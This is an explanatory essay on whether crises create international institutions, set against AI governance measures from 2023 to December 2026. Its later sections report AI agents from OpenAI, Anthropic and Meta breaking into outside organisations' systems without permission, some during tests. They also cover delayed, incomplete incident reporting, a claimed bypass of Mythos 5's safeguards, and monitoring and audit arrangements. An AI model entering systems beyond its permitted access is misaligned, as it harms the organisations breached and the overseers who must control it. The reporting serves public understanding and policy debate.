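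Governments never agreed on what had caused the crisis. The US Congress set up a commission to find out, but passed its main reform law in July 2010, six months before the commission reported. The commission's six Democratic appointees blamed weak regulation and reckless banks. Three of the four Republicans gave more weight to worldwide flows of credit, and the fourth blamed government housing policy. This disagreement made it easier for later governments to undo parts of the law. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, failed in 2023. Its managers had made serious mistakes, but the US central bank, in its own review, also blamed the looser supervision.

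The reforms made banks safer, and they came within about two years because regulators already had a committee and a rulebook that they regularly revised.

### The pandemic agreement without signatures

Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so it seems a much stronger case for an international institution than Chernobyl was. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of talks. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

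By early December 2026 no country had ratified the pandemic agreement, because it was not yet open for signature. Governments had postponed the hardest question to an annex, and according to PAHO, the health organisation for the Americas, countries can sign the agreement only after that annex is adopted. The annex is supposed to ensure that countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries want binding contracts with drug companies in return for sharing.

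Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), in May 2026. That September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In November they promised to finish the annex in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, WHO, 2026).

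Governments were much faster to amend an older set of rules, the International Health Regulations, which already required countries to report outbreaks. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025. Like ICAO's technical standards, the amendments bind every country that does not object in time, without fresh ratification. The United States objected, but the most useful legal result of the pandemic so far has still probably come from a procedure that existed before it.

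### Versailles and the Iran deal

Public anger can push governments towards terms their own experts oppose. Leicht cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles as an example, arguing that the desire to punish Germany overrode expert advice and that the resulting hardship helped destroy the Weimar Republic. Keynes, then a British Treasury official at the peace conference, resigned over the terms. The claim about Weimar is more doubtful. Many historians give the treaty less of the blame, because Germany paid only a small part of the reparations and its democracy survived until the Depression.

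The Treaty of Versailles contained the Covenant of the League of Nations. This did the League lasting harm, because many Germans saw the League as the victors' instrument and the US Senate could not reject the peace terms without rejecting the League as well. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations kept the Charter separate from the peace treaties. Anyone drafting an AI treaty for use after a disaster could likewise keep lasting rules separate from decisions about blame and compensation.

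No nuclear disaster preceded the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, though there had been years of alarm about Iran's uranium enrichment. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Other governments lifted sanctions in return. The deal covered one country and one danger. Leicht admires it for winning the support of China and Russia as well as the West.

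The deal took effect in January 2016. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. The United States could leave easily because the deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so its survival depended on who held office in Washington. Leicht calls it far more effective than many other efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, but that is hard to accept because its limits held for only about three and a half years. The deal does show that a narrow agreement can win over rivals.

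### What decides the result

Four conditions seem to matter: whether a draft was ready, whether governments agreed on the cause, whether people could see the damage and trace it to a source, and how long attention lasted.

| | Draft or model | Agreement on the cause | Visible, traceable damage | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Yes, on the late warning | Yes, from one reactor | Long enough for a narrow text |
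| 2008 crisis | Existing bank standards | No | Visible, but with many possible culprits | About two years |
| Covid-19 | Health regulations, and a 2011 scheme for sharing flu viruses | No, governments dispute where the virus came from | Visible, but not traced to an agreed source | Faded before the talks ended |
| Climate change | Treaties since 1992 | Yes, among scientists | Spread over decades and billions of emitters | Rises and falls |

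Public attention can fade quickly after a crisis. Late in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller. Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal programme of flood defences for the city in 1965, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

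Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who co-chaired the pandemic talks, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations also lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. Delay is especially hard on small countries. Some governments sent 20 to 25 experts to the talks, while African countries often had only one or two each, and 47 of them worked as a group to make up for it.

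The concessions governments have to make may matter more than any of these conditions. The Chernobyl convention called only for sharing information, while the pandemic annex calls for some countries to hand over valuable samples and others to guarantee medicines. A ready draft saves time on wording, but it doesn't settle what each country must give up, and the 2011 flu scheme has not prevented the dispute over other pathogens. Nobody can measure how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and the people choosing them already know how they ended.

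Chesterman gives climate change as an example of a crisis that has not been enough, even though governments had a ready text and scientific agreement. They adopted a framework convention in 1992, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Scientists can estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular heatwave, but nobody can trace the heatwave to one country's power stations. Cutting emissions also costs voters money now. Gilens and colleagues caution against treating climate as typical of prevention, because it divides the American parties more than almost any other subject. Slow harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs, might resemble climate change, while an attack on a power grid would be closer to Chernobyl.

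### The crises that nobody counts

People who conclude that crises create institutions usually start from the institutions that exist, and so overlook the crises that produced none. Suppose that ten of 100 crises each produce an institution, and that one more institution appears without a crisis. A historian who studies only the eleven institutions will find that ten followed a crisis, and may conclude that crises usually produce institutions, even though 90 of the 100 did not.

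The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, far more than the 31 deaths Soviet authorities had reported from Chernobyl by September 1986. No worldwide convention on reporting chemical accidents followed. According to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, the UN's environment programme proposed one after Chernobyl, modelled on the nuclear agreements, but governments settled for a regional convention, centred on Europe, in 1992. The gas at Bhopal had not crossed a border, so other governments had less reason to demand a warning system.

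Healy and Malhotra's data largely avoid this bias, because they include ordinary disasters as well as famous ones. More damage in a county reliably brought more relief, but not more spending on preparedness. Katrina did prompt new money for levees, even in California, where voters approved $4.1 billion of flood defences the following year. The researchers think only very prominent disasters have this effect.

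The record also leaves out the kind of disaster Bostrom feared, because nobody would survive to study it. Past recoveries therefore cannot show how likely humanity is to recover from the next disaster.

Near misses help somewhat, because they can frighten governments without killing large numbers of people. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both governments knew how close they had come to war, whereas a near miss that an AI company kept secret would not put the same pressure on governments.

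## What has been built for advanced AI before a catastrophe, 2023 to December 2026

By early December 2026, no AI system had caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but governments and companies had already set up summits, testing institutes, UN bodies and a system for reviewing new models. Much of this work still followed smaller incidents, and few of the new bodies can compel a developer or a government to do anything.

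### Summits and testing institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models, and other countries soon founded their own. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them.

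Government enthusiasm for AI safety faded in 2025. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes that year, and the February summit in Paris was about "AI Action" instead of "AI Safety". According to Chesterman, many attendees thought it was more of a trade show. Neither country signed the closing statement. India called its February 2026 meeting the "AI Impact Summit". The summits have no founding treaty, so each host can choose a new subject. This makes them adaptable, but it also let governments drop the original purpose without a vote.

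The British institute kept testing models after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model, in the weeks before release. Government testing of a foreign company's model responds to one of the newer conditions, the companies' hold on technical knowledge. But Britain had no treaty right to see the model, and Anthropic could have refused. LawAI notes that Germany has since established an AI Security Institute too.

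### New bodies at the UN and in Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It used a resolution, so governments did not have to negotiate a treaty. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel may not study military uses of AI.

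China chose an older kind of institution, one with states as members, like the bodies of the 1940s. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). Görgen, who advises Brazil's development ministry, describes the organization's aim as a multilateral approach to AI that reflects the interests of poorer countries. The United States, home to the companies with the strongest models, is not a founder.

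| | What it can do | Whom it binds | Closest older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from 2023 | Issue joint statements and collect promises from companies | Nobody | G7 and climate summits |
| Testing institutes, from 2023 | Test models that developers choose to share | Nobody | National standards laboratories |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | Review the evidence and report every year | Nobody | The UN climate panel |
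| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | Bring governments, companies and others together once a year | Nobody | The UN's Internet Governance Forum |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Organise cooperation among its members | Its members at most | UN agencies with states as members |

The UN's AI panel is modelled on the climate panel but works much faster than that panel, which takes five years or more to complete a full assessment. On 21 September 2026, the AI panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", though the warning obliged nobody to act. This was about two months after AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Ho and colleagues had worried in 2023 that a panel like the climate one would be too slow, but this one has kept up reasonably well so far.

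The warning came at the start of the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. Aguirre (2026) describes that week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On the Monday, Finland, Norway and twenty other countries declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On the Wednesday Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

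Two leading American developers were therefore asking for more international governance than their president would accept. Leicht had expected the United States to refuse because it could regulate AI at home without help. Trump's refusal fits that prediction, although by then his administration was doing a good deal at home.

### How Washington came to review new models

Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The change came after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public because it could find security flaws in software so quickly.

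A draft order from May 2026 would have let the government see such models 90 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* relays an account that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, who has advised him on AI. The order he signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days. It set up this process:

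1. Officials design secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
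4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their weaknesses first.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this sort of resilience measure, and the clearinghouse would be useful even if no developer shared a model early.

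The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order cites none. Ten days later the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop a release. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

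Accounts of the reason differ. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way to bypass the safeguards and gain dangerous access to Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, and that the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot tell who was right because the government has not published its evidence.

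The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the department had lifted the controls. The episode lasted eighteen days.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the administration's request, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration approved a wider release in July. In early August the White House and the leading companies settled the details of the voluntary framework, and smaller developers complained that they could not read it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The framework was still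 unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the order was really setting up compulsory approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, argues the same and warns that a president could use such a system to favour friends and punish critics.

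The June order and the export controls do not strictly conflict, though the Center for American Progress also sees a contradiction between them. The order denies only that its own section authorises licensing, and it leaves other legal powers alone. The stronger objection is that, in practice, a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will probably find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

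Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wants one that Congress has written into law, with a transparent process and technical evidence. It argued that the June directive met none of these standards. The Center for American Progress would add court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

### The summer's incidents and the September accord

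Mythos's capabilities had already alarmed officials, and over the summer AI agents caused further alarm by actually breaking into computer systems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) lists several cases involving OpenAI. In June one of its agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Others got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and OpenAI did not notice until Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions. The company announced new safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in in July, but another intrusion followed on 20 September.

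Other developers had similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents that it published alongside its own rules for reporting them. OpenAI took at least ten days to report the intrusion, while the Soviet government disclosed Chernobyl, a far more serious event, within three days. No international rule required a report in either case.

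On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign. The accord calls for four layers of control:

| Layer | Its job |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use |
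| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| An outside auditor | Assess the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from all of these and oversee repairs |

The AI accord's audit arrangement closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts. After the energy firm Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress strengthened that system by law and created a public board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no such board, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

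The accord set no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed a timetable with the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise on the last layer is weaker. Companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

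Auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards for them to check, and each company will write its own standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had found a similar fault in an earlier proposal, OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's proposal reads as a list of duties, but the duties have to come in a certain order, and audits and comparable safety reports depend on groundwork that the proposal does not mention.

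### Planned or improvised?

The American measures look mostly improvised. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules for doing so, and the Brennan Center (2026) calls the June ban chaotic. The government adapted an export law to deal with a flaw in a product's safeguards, then reversed itself within three weeks.

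The June order is also backward-looking, though it came much faster. Officials wrote it within two months of seeing a model that was good at hacking. Its threshold measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen unless that model could also hack well. The September accord is broader and mentions biological and chemical dangers, but its clause about models entering systems in unintended ways closely matches that summer's incidents.

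On the other hand, officials could build on existing work. By 2026 the leading developers had testing teams and written safety policies, and the British and American institutes had several years of experience. A draft of the order existed before the export controls and the Hugging Face break-in. This is roughly what Kingdon would predict, since he argued that ideas specialists have already developed can advance quickly once a problem frightens politicians.

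It is also a partial success for people who want action before a catastrophe. An alarming demonstration and some embarrassing break-ins were enough to move a government that disliked regulation, but only towards national and mostly voluntary measures. The same events led to declarations at the UN but no agreement between the United States and China on testing or inspection.

### What the companies promised to do at a threshold

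Anthropic published the first detailed conditional commitment by an AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most such policies work in roughly the same way:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
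2. It tests new models for signs of that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, stronger safeguards become compulsory. They include filters on what the model will answer and better protection against theft.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release, and in some cases stops training.

These promises were an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. A company could say beforehand what it would do if tests detected a danger, without having to predict when the danger would arrive. The promises were also easy to make in 2023, when the higher thresholds seemed distant. Companies' willingness to keep them was tested as models approached those thresholds.

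| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards if a model might substantially help someone make weapons | It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but about a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard to leave out theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model |
| OpenAI: stronger safeguards for "High" capability | It applied them in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent because of biological risks; that April it had given itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection |
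| Anthropic: pause training if safety measures fall behind | It gave up this promise as a unilateral commitment in February 2026 |
| Google, at the Seoul summit: be open about its safety testing | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety report weeks later |
| xAI: finish its draft safety policy within three months | It took about six, until August 2025 |

The companies mostly kept their promises to add safeguards. In the first two cases, they acted on a suspicion that the model was dangerous, without proof, which is what a precautionary rule should achieve. But they loosened the promises that might have made them stop. Anthropic explained in 2026 that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's clause about rivals reflects the same worry.

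This reasoning is hard to dismiss, but it applied just as well in 2023. Anthropic's original policy was supposed to encourage competitors and governments to adopt similar limits, but too few did. The result fits Dafoe's argument that people will agree to burdensome terms while the burden is remote. But nobody else had signed Anthropic's promise, so Anthropic could rewrite it when the burden came closer.

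Anthropic also withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, two months after dropping its commitment to pause. A company may withhold a dangerous model without having promised to, but outsiders then have less basis for holding it accountable.

The policies also focused largely on what customers might do with a finished model, whereas most of the 2026 break-ins that companies disclosed began in tests before release. According to *New York Times* reporting that Görgen summarises, OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face incident that nobody was monitoring the new models closely enough during testing. Managers told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, but a written threshold is of little use if the company rushes the tests meant to show whether a model has crossed it.

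Laws have begun to support some of these promises. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A company can still weaken its policy, but it must publish the change and explain why. In Europe, the AI Act's code of practice calls for similar policies.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The letter leaves open when anyone should use these tools to slow down. It is a clear case of anticipatory design, because governments would need a way to check one another's research before they could agree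 to limit it.

Their employers also published plans that summer, each modelled on an existing institution. Görgen compares three of them. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The new agency would require outside testing of every model above a certain amount of computing power, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Altman suggested an international forum like the IAEA, but led by the United States. Countries that followed the forum's standards would get access to the technology.

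Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. In November his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer with a model much stronger than its predecessor would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

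The waiting period is the newest part. Aircraft regulators focus on how a finished product affects the public, whereas this rule would slow the use of one model to help create another. As a law, it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which addresses the problem that made Anthropic's own promise fail. It would not bind Chinese developers working in China, so American companies would still worry about falling behind them.

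Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry has gained control of the rules that govern it, often to keep out competitors. The charge has some basis, because large companies can afford evaluators and legal teams more easily than new ones, and Anthropic would have time to study its rivals' products during a compulsory wait. Thresholds can reduce this problem if they exempt small developers, as OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023.

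But Sacks had praised the September accord, under which the same companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors. That gives the industry more control than a law allowing the government to stop its training runs. The danger of capture is a better reason to look closely at who writes the tests and who can appeal than to have no public authority.

### Who is missing, and who checks the companies

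LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argues that voluntary reports from companies have not been enough. Arnold wants compulsory reporting, officials with the power to investigate, and a clear view of how companies use their models internally, all in place before the next major incident. This would be a modest institution by post-war standards, similar to what governments agreed to five months after Chernobyl.

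Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants far more. He would have every country require a license to build or release AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the development of AI that improves itself. A country without AI companies could still keep unsafe products out of its market, which gives smaller countries a role that most proposals overlook. But a government that depends on American models might hesitate to ban them.

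Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning another body of their own, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents. Görgen objects that the companies that failed to contain or promptly disclose their own incidents would be writing the rules on disclosure. Their engineers know more than anyone else about how such failures happen, so some involvement seems unavoidable. Experts also draft the standards for civil aviation, but governments adopt them.

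Most countries have no part in these arrangements. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. The UN panel and Dialogue have since given every country some access to the discussion, and the organisation in Shanghai gives its members another forum, but neither the UN bodies nor the Shanghai organisation can inspect an American model. The American arrangements cover the leading developers, but no other government has a vote in them, including Australia's, whose health system one of the agents broke into.
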